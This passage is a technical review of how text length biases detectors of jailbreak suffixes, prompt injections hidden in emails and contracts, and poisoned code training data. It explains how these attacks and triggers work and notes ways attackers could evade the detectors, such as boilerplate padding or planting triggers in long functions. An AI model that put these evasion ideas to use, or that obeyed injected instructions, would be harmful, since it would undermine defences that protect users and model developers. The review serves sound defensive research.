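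Two rare words sent alone can trigger an alarm that they would not trigger inside a paragraph, because marking a whole message as adversarial adds no switching penalty. Hu and colleagues noticed frequent false alarms on the first token, which has no context, so they cancelled the effect of its surprisal. But their default for μ is −1, which slightly favors the adversarial label, so their formula, applied literally, would flag every one-token message.

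A second version of the method gives the probability that a prompt contains any adversarial tokens. It adds up the probabilities of all possible adversarial stretches, and a longer prompt has more of them. Each stretch usually contributes very little in ordinary text, so length may have only a small effect on the score.

Both versions perfectly separated 107 attacks from 107 harmless examples, but the test was easy to pass using length alone. The attacks were requests with a suffix, and the harmless examples were requests without one. In the simulation of the 2023 attack data described earlier, requests averaged 14.5 tokens and complete attacks about 42, with little overlap. If Hu and colleagues' prompts were similar, a program that only counted tokens would also have separated them almost perfectly.

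Their token-level results are more informative. With the smallest GPT-2 model and default settings, the detector found 98% of the adversarial tokens, and 89% of the tokens it marked were adversarial. The fair baseline would mark the last 28 or so tokens of every attack, and it might also do well because the suffixes have similar lengths.

Another token-level score subtracts the predictive entropy at each position from the surprisal of the token that arrives there, and divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size:

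(surprisal − predictive entropy) / ln |V|

In the earlier example, the predictive entropy after "Please reset my" was 1.28 nats. The surprisal is 0.92 for "password" and 11.5 for "walrus", so subtracting the entropy gives −0.36 and 10.2. Dividing by the natural log of the vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens, gives scores of −0.03 and 0.94.

Subtracting the entropy can remove much of the penalty on the opening of a text. The first word is hard to predict, but the model's entropy is also high there, so the surprisal and entropy partly cancel. They are guaranteed to cancel on average only in text that the model itself generates. The average of these differences is still noisier for short inputs and dilutes a short anomaly, and their maximum still tends to rise with the number of tokens.

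### A running sum of entropies

Fluent attacks may contain no single window that stands out. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore add up small deviations over many tokens. They use a running sum called CUSUM, a method from 1954 for noticing when a process has shifted. Their detector works as follows:

1. Run the model over the system prompt and record the predictive entropy at each position.
2. Take the median of these entropies as the baseline. Take the median distance from it, multiplied by 1.4826, as the normal spread.
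3. At each token of the user's message, subtract the baseline from the entropy and divide by the spread. Call the result *z*.
4. Add *z* to the running sum and subtract a constant *k*, called the slack. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Use the highest value the sum reaches as the prompt's score, and flag the prompt if the score reaches a threshold *h*.

The table shows the running sum for eight invented tokens at three values of the slack.

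| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.1 | |
| Sum, slack 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Sum, slack 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Sum, slack −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Positive slack removes small deviations before they build up, while negative slack adds to the sum at every token, even when the entropy equals the baseline.

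Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six chat models, using 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts per model. The attacks came from five methods, several of which aim for readable suffixes. The benign prompts came from a multilingual question-answering dataset and a collection of instructions, and their perplexity was matched to that of the fluent attacks.

On LLaMA-2-7B, the running sum with zero slack had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the best of five window sizes and 0.46 for whole-prompt perplexity. The F1 scores were 0.82 for the running sum and 0.74 for windows, while a rule that flagged everything would score 0.67. The advantage was smaller on other models. On Vicuna-7B the F1 scores were nearly equal, and a detector that used only the most surprising token had the higher AUROC, at 0.85 against 0.82.

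The gain came mostly from summing and less from using entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running sum of surprisals did even better, with an AUROC of 0.92. Taking the highest single value instead gave 0.78 for surprisal and 0.71 for entropy. However, summing can also make the score grow with length.

The detector also located the suffixes. On LLaMA-2-7B, every alarm on an attack came inside the suffix. These attacks made up 79.6% of the prompts that triggered the detector, and the other 20.4% were benign. This is limited evidence against a length effect, because the suffix comes after a request that is probably short. Any sum that needs several dozen tokens to reach the threshold would therefore raise its alarm inside the suffix.

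Alshaalan and Rodrigues also left one attack method out when setting the threshold, then tested the detector on that method. With zero slack, average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the 0.47 to 0.51 for windows. Much of this fall could be due to the small proportion of attacks in the test. Suppose a detector catches 85% of attacks and flags 22% of benign prompts, roughly the rates implied by the LLaMA-2-7B results. Its F1 is about 0.82 on equal numbers of each, but 0.57 on 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts.

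The running sum's loss of its advantage over windows is more informative. With a slack of −0.5, it kept a lead of only 0.02 to 0.03 in F1, and the AUROCs were similar. However, the comparison favours windows, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked the best window size for each held-out method afterwards.

### How fast the sum grows with length

Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the benign prompts and the attacks by perplexity but not by length, and they report no length distributions. Their results therefore don't show how well a detector that only counted tokens would have done. The mathematics of running sums shows how much length could matter.

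Suppose that the values of *z* are pure noise, independent of one another, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *On the Maximum Drawdown of a Brownian Motion* (2004) derives how the largest fall of a random path grows with time. Turned upside down, the same result gives the largest rise, which is the detector's score. With zero slack, it averages about 1.25√T after *T* tokens. With positive slack the growth is logarithmic, and with negative slack it is close to linear. *Limiting Distribution of Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Drift* gives the formula for the logarithmic case, which for a slack of 0.5 comes to

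ln(T / 8) + 1.96

For a slack of −0.5, the average is about T/2 + 2.

| Tokens | Slack 0.5 | Slack 0 | Slack −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.8 | 8.9 | 27 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 52 |
| 200 | 5.2 | 17.7 | 102 |
| 400 | 5.9 | 25.1 | 202 |

These formulas treat the path as continuous, so they give values about one unit higher than a sum over separate tokens. With a slack of −0.5, the score of ordinary text is only slightly more than half its token count.

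At zero slack, noise alone is unlikely to explain the results. Alshaalan and Rodrigues give a threshold of 43.9 on their conference poster, and the average maximum of independent noise would not reach that level until about 1,230 tokens. Their plots cover only about 150 tokens. Dependence between neighbouring tokens would make the maximum grow faster. If it tripled the variance of the sum, as in the earlier example of correlated surprisals, the average maximum would reach the threshold at about 410 tokens.

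A baseline that is slightly too low could matter more. If ordinary user text has an average *z* of 0.1 instead of 0, the sum drifts upwards by 10 over 100 tokens and by 40 over 400. The baseline could be too low even if the user writes exactly like the system prompt, because the detector subtracts the median entropy, which is lower than the mean when a model is sure of most next tokens and very unsure of a few. But the typical benign prompt in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's plots stays well below the threshold, which suggests that the drift is usually small over those lengths.

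The effect of slack on F1 could come from prompt length or from small rises in entropy. On all six models, F1 was highest with a slack of −0.5 and lowest, or tied for lowest, with 0.5. On Vicuna-7B, it was 0.85, 0.77 and 0.71 for slacks of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the running sum with the highest slack did worse than the best window, which scored 0.77. Length would produce this order if the attacks are longer than the benign prompts. But a fluent suffix may also raise the entropy by less than half the normal spread, and a slack of 0.5 would cancel that rise. If the attacks are shorter than the benign prompts, length makes them harder to detect, and the true signal is stronger than the results suggest.

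### Could shorter benign prompts explain the perplexity-gap results?

Alshaalan and Rodrigues repeated the test with benign prompts of higher perplexity. They multiplied the target perplexities by 2 or 3, selected new benign prompts to match, and kept the same attacks. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| | Matched perplexity | Multiplied by 2 | Multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
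| Running sum, slack −0.5 | 0.894 | 0.915 | 0.924 |
| Running sum, slack 0 | 0.870 | 0.880 | 0.884 |
| Running sum, slack 0.5 | 0.827 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Best window | 0.833 | 0.815 | 0.804 |

Windowed scores naturally do worse when benign text becomes more surprising. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that the running sum still performs well because benign entropies stay steady even at high perplexity, while attacks cause abrupt changes. But every column used the same attacks, so the attack scores did not change, and any improvement must come from the new benign prompts scoring lower.

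One possible reason is that searching for benign prompts with three times the perplexity also selects short prompts, because average surprisal tends to be higher and noisier in short texts. Tripling perplexity adds 1.1 nats to average surprisal, and cutting a text from 100 tokens to 20 adds almost as much on the illustrative curve. The same cut would lower the sequential score's average maximum on pure noise from 12.5 to 5.6 with zero slack, and from about 52 to 12 with a slack of −0.5. The real effect on perplexity is probably smaller, because the model reads the system prompt before the user's message.

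This is an untested hypothesis. The table fits it, since AUROC rises most where the sum grows fastest with length and does not rise where the growth is logarithmic. The same pattern could arise if high-perplexity benign prompts contain more text that the model predicts confidently but wrongly, such as unusual spellings, which would have high surprisal but low entropy. F1 also fell slightly on the two Vicuna models with zero slack as the benign perplexities rose, which is some evidence against a general length effect.

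The answer also affects how to interpret the reported savings in calls to Llama Guard. Using the running sum to choose which of 17,297 prompts to send to the first version of Llama Guard avoided 42% of the calls, compared with 18% for the best windowed filter, at about the same F1. Alshaalan and Rodrigues drew the benign prompts in that stream with the multiplier of 3, so many of them may have been unusually short.

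Testing the hypothesis would require every prompt's token count and score. The decisive check is to reselect the benign prompts to match the attacks on length at every multiplier, then compute the AUROC within narrow length bands. The change in length explains the improvement if it disappears under this check, but the hypothesis is wrong if the AUROC still rises by the same amount. A baseline that uses only token count at each multiplier would also show how much of the original separation length alone could achieve.

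## How does length affect the detection of instructions hidden in documents?

An assistant that summarises emails or reviews contracts reads text written by strangers, and an attacker may need only a few sentences of that text to insert instructions. A perplexity filter can miss those sentences because they are ordinary prose that the scoring model predicts fairly well, or because they are improbable but make up too little of the scored text. Longer documents mainly make the second problem worse.

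### Which text should the filter score?

A filter can score everything the assistant reads, including its system prompt and the conversation so far, or it can score only the retrieved document, either whole or in segments. Suppose an injected instruction has 40 tokens and ordinary text averages 3 nats per token, a perplexity of about 20. The mixing formula gives the following perplexities for a garbled instruction averaging 9 nats per token and a fluent one averaging 4.

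| Text scored | Tokens | Garbled instruction | Fluent instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole context | 8,000 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Retrieved email | 400 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| Segment containing the instruction | 50 | 2,441 | 44.7 |

With the noise assumed earlier (3 nats between tokens and 0.5 between documents), the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary 400-token emails is a perplexity of about 68, and both versions of the attack would usually fall below it. For 50-token segments the threshold is about 93, which catches the garbled instruction easily but the fluent one only about 13% of the time. Splitting a document into segments therefore solves the dilution problem, but it doesn't make a fluent attack look unusual, and a long document has more segments that can trigger false alarms.

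Scoring the whole context also makes the result depend on the length of the conversation. The filter could flag an email early in a conversation but pass the same email later, when the preceding text dilutes its effect on the average. Averaging over only the email's tokens avoids this. The scoring model can still be given the conversation as context, which reduces the extra perplexity that the email's opening words would have without it.

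Dilution also appears in real collections. *Someone Hid It* (2026) studies short strings inserted into documents to mislead search systems. It reports that the insertions raised perplexity, but every document stayed below the highest perplexity in the original collection.

Scoring every token takes a lot of computation when there are many long documents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) rejected full-text perplexity as too computationally intensive for a survey of more than 1.2 billion web pages, and searched for 3,963 known attack phrases instead.

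### The perplexity filter in the Gemini study

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tested a filter that scores only the text an attacker could control, such as a retrieved email. Three automated methods generated the attacks. Beam Search adds a string of unrelated tokens to an instruction, while Actor Critic and TAP use language models to write and revise readable instructions. The table shows the share of attack texts that the filter caught at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives.

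| Attack method | Text it produces | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Partly unreadable | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Readable | 0% | 0% |

The study attributes the difference to the very low token probabilities of the unreadable strings. The readable attacks cause no comparable spike in perplexity. Dilution probably doesn't explain those misses, because the filter scored the attack text itself, not a long document around it. These zeros are evidence that fluent instructions can have ordinary perplexity even when little other text is averaged in.

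The Beam Search figures may rest on very few attacks. A rate of 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16, and the study generated fewer than 20 attack texts per method in its later experiments. If there were 16 attacks here, the 95% confidence interval for this rate would run from about 41% to 89%.

Beam Search texts also contain a readable part, which dilutes the unreadable one. Of the window sizes the researchers tried, 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% of attacks with no false positives and 90.5% at a 1% false positive rate. They do not specify which model these attacks targeted, so the gain over scoring the whole email is unclear. They also chose the window size on the same data they used to measure detection, which somewhat inflates the result.

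The filter did much worse on Gemini 2.0. At the same 1% false positive rate, the best Beam Search attack still succeeded 98% of the time and the best TAP attack 99.8%. The model, the task and the measure had all changed. The measure for 1.5 was how many attack texts the filter caught, while for 2.0 it was the success rate of the best text each method found. An attacker can send that one text to many people, and a filter that scores only the email will pass it every time. If each of 16 texts had an independent 25% chance of passing, there would be a 99% chance that at least one passed.

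The study warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause false positives, so one threshold may not suit every topic. Length also affects these false positives. Suppose an email contains a 30-token link at 6 nats per token and the rest averages 3. The email's perplexity is about 122 if it has 50 tokens, but only about 24 if it has 500. A whole-email filter will therefore mostly flag short messages with links. A windowed filter can flag the link in either message, and longer messages tend to contain more links. The study's account of the filter gives no results by email length, so it does not show how large these effects were.

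### Trained detectors on long documents

Most of the evidence on longer documents comes from trained classifiers and other detectors that do not use perplexity. It shows that length can affect detection, but it does not measure length's effect on perplexity.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such detectors on academic papers, résumés, code changes and email threads. The inputs were thousands to tens of thousands of tokens long, compared with tens to a few hundred in most earlier benchmarks. The main attack was a fluent message that claimed to come from someone in authority. The version for academic papers is about 130 words long, less than 2% of a 10,000-token submission.

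The table gives the range of error rates over the four kinds of document, with 100 machine-written examples of each.

| Detector | Benign documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 0% |
| Embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% |
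| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |

Real documents gave a similar pattern. Four of the nine detectors gave the same verdict on every machine-written document, whether or not it contained an attack. Length could be the cause. Known-answer detection asks a model to repeat a secret word while it reads the document, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. A long harmless document might also distract the model and so be flagged. A classifier that reads only the first 512 tokens would miss any instruction placed later. But the table has no short versions of the same documents, so the errors could also come from the type of text or a poorly chosen threshold.

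Liu and colleagues also split each document into segments, ran the detector on each one and flagged the document if any segment was flagged. With smaller segments, most detectors missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms. No segment size gave a good balance. Large segments could produce this pattern by diluting the hidden instructions, and many small segments could produce it by giving the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. However, changing the segment size without resetting the threshold also shifts both error rates, even if the detector still ranks attacks above benign documents equally well.

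The benchmark's controlled length test covers defences that try to remove an injection or make the model ignore it. The paper and the attack stayed the same, while the input was either the abstract, the abstract with two sections, or the complete paper. Attacks on MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded 0%, 2% and 78% of the time. For PromptLocate, which tries to find and delete the injected text, the rates were 13%, 19% and 45%. But the full-paper results for all seven conditions in this test are identical to averages over all four tasks in the main results, so they may not be comparable with the results for shorter inputs. For paper review alone, the main results give rates of 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B and 56% for PromptLocate. The increase with length looks large with either set of full-paper figures.

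*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) separates how length affects a classifier's ranking of documents from how it affects where the threshold should be set. The classifier is meant to detect instructions that lie dormant until a trigger, such as the user saying "thanks". It scores overlapping 15-word windows and keeps the highest score. The researchers cut emails from one collection to seven lengths, with 500 benign and 500 injected documents at each. Four of the lengths are shown here.

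| Words | AUROC | Benign documents flagged at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0000 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 30.6% |
| 500 | 0.9996 | 85.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.9978 | 100% |

The classifier ranked attacks above benign documents almost perfectly at every length, but the fixed threshold became useless on long documents. An evaluator who looked only at the false positive rate would wrongly conclude that the classifier could no longer detect the attacks.

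They also tested whether the problem came from unfamiliar kinds of text. With all documents cut to 100 words, a threshold set for 5% false positives on Enron emails flagged 5.5% of government reports. With complete documents, a threshold recalibrated the same way flagged 83.9% of the reports. The typical report had 6,690 words, compared with 200 for an Enron email. The change from emails to reports was the same in both tests, so it cannot explain the jump.

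### Nested prefixes of legal contracts

*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested eleven small classifiers ("guards") on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones. The median contract had more than 6,000 tokens. Most guards read 512 tokens at a time, and a contract counted as flagged if the guard flagged any chunk of it. The guards' false positive rates on unmodified contracts ranged from 0% to 92% in the private collection and from 0% to 100% in the public one.

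Documents with more chunks can still trigger fewer false alarms. The public contracts averaged 21 chunks and the private ones 14.7, yet six of the eleven guards flagged a smaller share of the public contracts. For those guards, differences in content evidently outweighed the extra chances of error. Flagging rates also differed between studies. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged about 1% or less of each contract collection, while a detector of the same name flagged 41–95% of the machine-written documents in the previous table. The two studies used different text and fed it to the detector differently.

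To study length more directly, the researchers chose 300 positions in the middle of private contracts. They scored prefixes of 24 different lengths starting at each position, the shortest two tokens long. Each longer prefix contained all the shorter ones.

| Change in flag rate as the prefix grows | Guards |
|---|---|
| Rises to its ceiling by 16–24 tokens | deepset, DistilBERT |
| Falls by 37.3 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens | Prompt Guard 1 |
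| Stays flat, with many false alarms | TestSavant |
| Stays close to zero | Most of the others |

Length does not affect all trained guards in the same direction. DistilBERT flagged ordinary legal text once the input contained even part of a sentence, while Prompt Guard 1 mostly flagged short pieces.

Comparing whole contracts would make these effects harder to isolate. Order forms are usually shorter than master services agreements and contain different things, such as price lists. If a guard flagged order forms more often, an evaluator could not tell whether their length or their content was the cause. With nested prefixes, the comparison at each position is within one contract, so the author and subject stay the same.

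Extending a prefix changes its content as well as its length, so a prefix may start to look suspicious at 80 tokens because it now includes a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other provision". Averaging over 300 positions removes much of this problem, because text 80 tokens after an arbitrary point is not systematically different from text 10 tokens after it. But the 24 prefixes from one position share most of their words, so their scores are not 24 independent observations.

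Longer prefixes are also more complete. A two-token prefix is a fragment, unlike a real two-token message such as "Thank you", so Prompt Guard 1 may have been responding to broken sentences more than to shortness. Scoring complete clauses of the same lengths would help separate the two effects. The test also contains no attacks, so it measures how length affects false alarms but not how well a guard distinguishes attacks from benign text.

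The same test would take little compute for a perplexity detector. A token's surprisal doesn't depend on later tokens, so one pass over a 512-token passage gives the average surprisal of every shorter prefix. Scoring the same tokens again with the preceding pages of the contract as context would show how much of any fall in the average with length came from missing context.

### Is it the length or the surrounding text?

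An instruction that is easy to detect alone may be hard to detect inside a document. Heimann and colleagues tested this by scoring the same instructions alone and inserted into contracts. The percentages below cover only instructions that the guard flagged alone and contracts that it did not flag before the insertion.

| Guard | Blunt commands flagged alone | Contracts flagged after insertion |
|---|---|---|
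| Horizon Labs | 4 of 4 | 99% |
| PIGuard | 4 of 4 | 54% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3 of 4 | 2% |

ProtectAI v1 missed almost all of the commands when they were embedded in other text, but the added text hardly affected Horizon Labs. When the researchers rewrote the instructions as contract clauses and tested them without the surrounding text, PIGuard flagged only one of five and ProtectAI v1 flagged none. Splitting documents into shorter segments would not help a guard detect clauses that it misses even in isolation. Fluent injections pose a similar problem for a perplexity filter.

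A guard may also react to any inserted text. The study therefore also inserted harmless passages, including a routine clause about notices, about as long as the attacks. In comparisons between each altered contract and its original, Horizon Labs had an AUROC of about 0.89 for attacks in both collections. For the harmless insertions, its AUROC was 0.73 in the public contracts and 0.83 in the private ones, so much of the apparent detection was a response to text being added.

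In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) varied the text surrounding instructions while keeping its length fixed. The classifier ProtectAI v2 gave a set of harmlessly worded instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 inside documents. Biswas then surrounded the same kind of instruction with up to 600 characters of either coherent prose or neutral padding. At 600 characters, the probability was 0.007 with prose and 0.600 with padding, so added length alone cannot explain the drop, at least over this range. Prompt Guard 2 scored the instructions near zero throughout, so the test could not show whether length affects it. The choice of filler also matters in perplexity tests, because repetitive padding lowers perplexity more than ordinary prose of the same length does.

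*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) compares each defence on short and long versions of 694 passages with questions, using complete passages instead of fragments. To make the long versions, a language model expanded the text on either side of the sentence that answers each question, which was kept. The resulting contexts average 4,032 words. This method keeps the question and topic fixed but replaces most of the original writing with machine-written text. Such text is often more predictable to language models than human writing, so a fall in perplexity could come from the change of author as well as the added length. Cutting long human-written documents to several lengths avoids that problem but produces fragments again.

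## How does length affect the detection of unusual code?

Detectors of unusual code look for lines and functions with low naturalness, meaning that a language model assigns them low probability. Length affects the scores much as it does in prose, but a detector can measure the length of code in tokens, characters or lines, and the choice changes which programs look unusual.

### Are buggy lines less predictable?

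Lanchantin and Gao (2018), in *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks*, build on two earlier findings. In 2012 Abram Hindle and colleagues showed that simple language models can predict source code well. In 2015 Baishakhi Ray and colleagues used one such model to find bugs, an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the few tokens before it. Buggy lines were less predictable on average than other lines.

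The difference in entropy between buggy and other lines can be smaller than the noise in a single line's average. Lanchantin and Gao repeated the test with a neural network that reads Java one character at a time. They compared more than 10,000 buggy lines from the search engine Elasticsearch with as many other lines. Predictive entropy averaged 1.650 per character for the buggy lines and 1.593 for the others. If the entropy varied between characters with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the average of a 40-character line would be 0.16, almost three times the difference. For a ten-character line it would be 0.32.

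Length could also explain the gap if buggy lines were longer or shorter than others. *CODEBERT-NT* (Khanfir, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a length-only baseline on 2,253 buggy versions of Java programs. Ranking lines from most to fewest tokens found the bugs no better than random order. The paper's own method hides parts of a line one at a time, uses the code model CodeBERT to predict each hidden part, and scores the line by the model's lowest confidence. This method ranked buggy lines higher than the length baseline did in about 60% of comparisons.

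The minimum confidence in a line tends to fall as the line gets longer, just as the highest window score tends to rise. The minimum worked better than the average, which has no such tendency. But token count alone was useless for finding these bugs, so length probably does not explain the minimum's advantage.

The type of line also affects detection. Khanfir and colleagues left out imports, field declarations and lone brackets before ranking the rest. The remaining lines made up about 60% of the code but typically contained 90% of a bug's faulty lines. Putting the excluded lines back made n-gram models worse at finding bugs. A lone bracket has a surprisal near zero, while an import of an unfamiliar package may have a high one, and neither value is much evidence of whether the program's logic is faulty. A detector could compare each line only with lines of the same type, just as length bands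 limit comparison to inputs of similar length.

### What counts as the length of a program?

Names make the start of a program especially hard to predict, because programmers invent a variable's name once and then repeat it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Are AI Coders Snitches?* that code models give low probabilities to names at their first declaration, whether or not the code was in the models' training data. Suppose a name's surprisal is 8 nats at its first appearance and 0.5 at each later one. Its average surprisal is 4.25 nats in a short function where it appears twice, but 1.25 in a longer one where it appears ten times.

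Boilerplate lowers the average in a different way. If 100 tokens of ordinary code average 3 nats per token, adding a familiar 200-token licence notice that averages 0.1 lowers the file's average to 1.07. An attacker could use the notice as padding, and no human reviewer would find it odd.

Average surprisal also depends on the unit in the denominator. If the name `customerId` has a total surprisal of 6 nats, its average is 6 nats per token when the tokeniser keeps it whole and 3 when the tokeniser splits it in two. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) avoids this by dividing the surprisal in bits by the number of bytes of source text, which does not depend on the tokeniser. `customerId` then scores 0.87 bits per byte. But a two-letter name with the same total surprisal scores 4.33, so this unit makes short names look stranger than long ones.

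Wang and Barr aim to predict how readable people find a program. They score names, constants and assigned values separately because a single average doesn't show where the difficulty lies. They also score short names twice, first with 32 preceding tokens visible to the model and then with 256. A security detector could use this comparison to distinguish a name that is odd in its program from one that only looks odd because the model was given too little context.

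An attack can fill a whole line and still barely change the file's average surprisal per token. For example, an attacker might insert a 15-token statement averaging 6 nats per token into code that averages 2.

| Text scored | Tokens, including the statement | Increase in average (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The inserted line | 15 | 4.00 |
| Its function | 75 | 0.80 |
| Its file | 1,500 | 0.04 |

Scoring each line avoids this dilution but, as with short windows, adds noise and creates more chances for a false alarm. Line breaks are also partly a matter of style, since a C++ programmer can put several statements on one line and a Python programmer may spread one statement over several.

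### Finding poisoned code by deleting tokens

A detector can also compare a program with altered versions of itself. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* to find poisoned training data. In the attacks they study, an attacker plants a trigger in some of a model's training code, and the trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. One trigger adds the letters `rb` to a function or variable name. Another is dead code, a statement with no effect, such as `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");`.

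Both triggers raised the perplexity of C functions on average, and the dead code raised it more because it has more tokens. But the scores of clean and poisoned functions overlapped too much for any single threshold to separate them. Sun and colleagues therefore built KillBadCode, which looks for the trigger across the whole dataset:

1. Train a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it, on about 2,000 clean functions.
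2. Compute the average cross-entropy of each function in the suspect dataset.
3. Delete one token from the function, compute the average again, and restore the token. Repeat this for every token.
4. Whenever a deletion lowers the average, add the size of the drop to a running total for that token.
5. Treat the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and remove every function that contains any of them.

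Summing over the dataset matters because an ordinary token can seem more suspicious than the trigger in a single function. In one example, deleting `hex` lowered the score more than deleting the trigger `rb` did, but `rb` had a much higher total over all functions.

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on five kinds of poisoning in each of four datasets. It found all the poisoned functions in all 20 tests. The 20 false positive rates in the paper range from 0.5% to 23.4% and average 6.8%, although the abstract gives an average of 8.3%.

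The small 4-gram model worked much better than large models. On one dataset, the 4-gram version flagged 3.8% of clean functions, while a version using the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama flagged 92.9%. Sun and colleagues suggest that a large model can use the rest of the function to interpret an inserted token, so deleting the token changes perplexity little. The 4-gram model uses only the previous three tokens, and the trigger was not in its training data. Detection also depends on the tokeniser. With CodeBERT's tokeniser, which splits code into larger pieces, KillBadCode found only about 8% of the poisoned functions in this dataset.

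*A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds two checks to KillBadCode to reduce false positives, creating DetBadCode. The first keeps a suspected trigger only if it appears much more often with one training label than with another, as a trigger should. The second tests whether the suspected trigger can be removed from a function without breaking the function or changing its meaning. The `rb` in `get_credential_rb` can be removed, so DetBadCode discards the function. Across the three hardest kinds of poisoning in each dataset, the average false positive rate fell from 9.8% to 5.3%, and the detector still found every poisoned function. Both versions rely on clean reference code. When 0.5% of that code was poisoned, KillBadCode found almost none of the poisoned functions.

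### Length after deletion

KillBadCode compares each function with a version only one token shorter, so it might seem that length could no longer matter. But the drop in average cross-entropy still depends on how many tokens the function has. Suppose a function has *n* tokens with an average surprisal of *m*, and the deleted token has a surprisal of *s*. If the deletion does not affect the surprisal of later tokens, the average falls by

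drop = (s − m) / (n − 1)

Removing a trigger token with a surprisal of 12 nats from code that averages 3 nats per token lowers the average by 0.47 nats in a 20-token function but only 0.02 in a 400-token one, even though the token is equally improbable in both.

In practice, a deletion also changes how predictable the following tokens are. If it lowers their total surprisal by *c* nats, the drop becomes

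drop = (s + c − m) / (n − 1)

With a 4-gram model, deleting a token can change the probabilities of only the next three tokens, so *c* does not grow with the length of the function. But *c* can be negative. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the trigger was `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");`. Deleting any one of its tokens made the function harder to predict, probably because it left a broken statement, while deleting the ordinary token `static` made the function easier to predict.

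Adding up the drops over a dataset does not remove the effect of length, because short functions contribute more to the total. Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of their training functions, or about 219 in the smallest dataset. The table compares their trigger, using the figures above, with a hypothetical ordinary token that is only slightly surprising but much more common.

| Token | Functions containing it | Tokens per function | s − m (nats) | Total drop (nats) |
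|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in short functions | 219 | 20 | 9 | 104 |
| Trigger in long functions | 219 | 400 | 9 | 5 |
| Ordinary token | 2,000 | 100 | 1 | 20 |

An attacker could therefore make a trigger harder to find by planting it only in long functions. KillBadCode found every poisoned function in the published tests, but those tests did not deliberately put the triggers in long functions. A simple correction would be to multiply each drop by *n* − 1 before adding it to the total, so that the trigger contributes 9 nats per function at any length.

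The correction would work only if the software averages the surprisals. Yuan and colleagues' formula for cross-entropy sums them, but their diagram of the method shows the sum divided by the number of tokens. With a sum, deleting a token lowers the score by *s* + *c*, regardless of length. Almost every deletion would then count as an improvement, and common tokens would build up large totals.

Detectors that remove functions containing a suspected trigger also remove a larger share of long functions than short ones. If one in every 1,000 tokens of clean code matched a suspected trigger, KillBadCode would remove about 2% of clean 20-token functions but 33% of clean 400-token ones. The remaining training data would contain too few long functions. DetBadCode's checks should reduce this problem, because they discard some suspected triggers and keep functions in which the matching token is essential.

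### Scoring lines in context

Dead code usually takes up one or more complete lines. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, therefore delete whole lines instead of tokens. Their detector, DePA, works on a short program and a written description of its task:

1. Delete one line and use Code Llama to compute the perplexity of the description and the remaining code. Repeat this for every line.
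2. Score each line by averaging the perplexities of all the versions that still contain it.
3. Flag the program if any line scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average line.

A line scores highly if the program becomes easier to predict without it. Tsai and colleagues compared DePA with ONION, a 2021 method for finding words planted in prose. ONION deletes one word at a time and marks those whose removal lowers perplexity by more than a set amount. In tests where 5% of the programs contained dead code, DePA had an average F1 of 0.28. ONION had 0.09 with a small code model and at best 0.14 with Code Llama.

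A rule that flagged every program would also have an F1 of about 0.09, so most versions of ONION were no better. This could be another effect of length. Sun and colleagues used a threshold of zero in their own test of ONION. At that threshold, the deletion formula implies that any token with above-average surprisal raises an alarm, and every program has at least one such token unless all its surprisals are equal. Deleting a token can also change the surprisals of later tokens, which can cancel some of these alarms, but a longer program has more tokens that might still raise one.

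AUROC gives a better comparison here. DePA reached 0.80 and the versions of ONION scored between 0.50 and 0.61, so DePA is better at ranking poisoned programs above clean ones.

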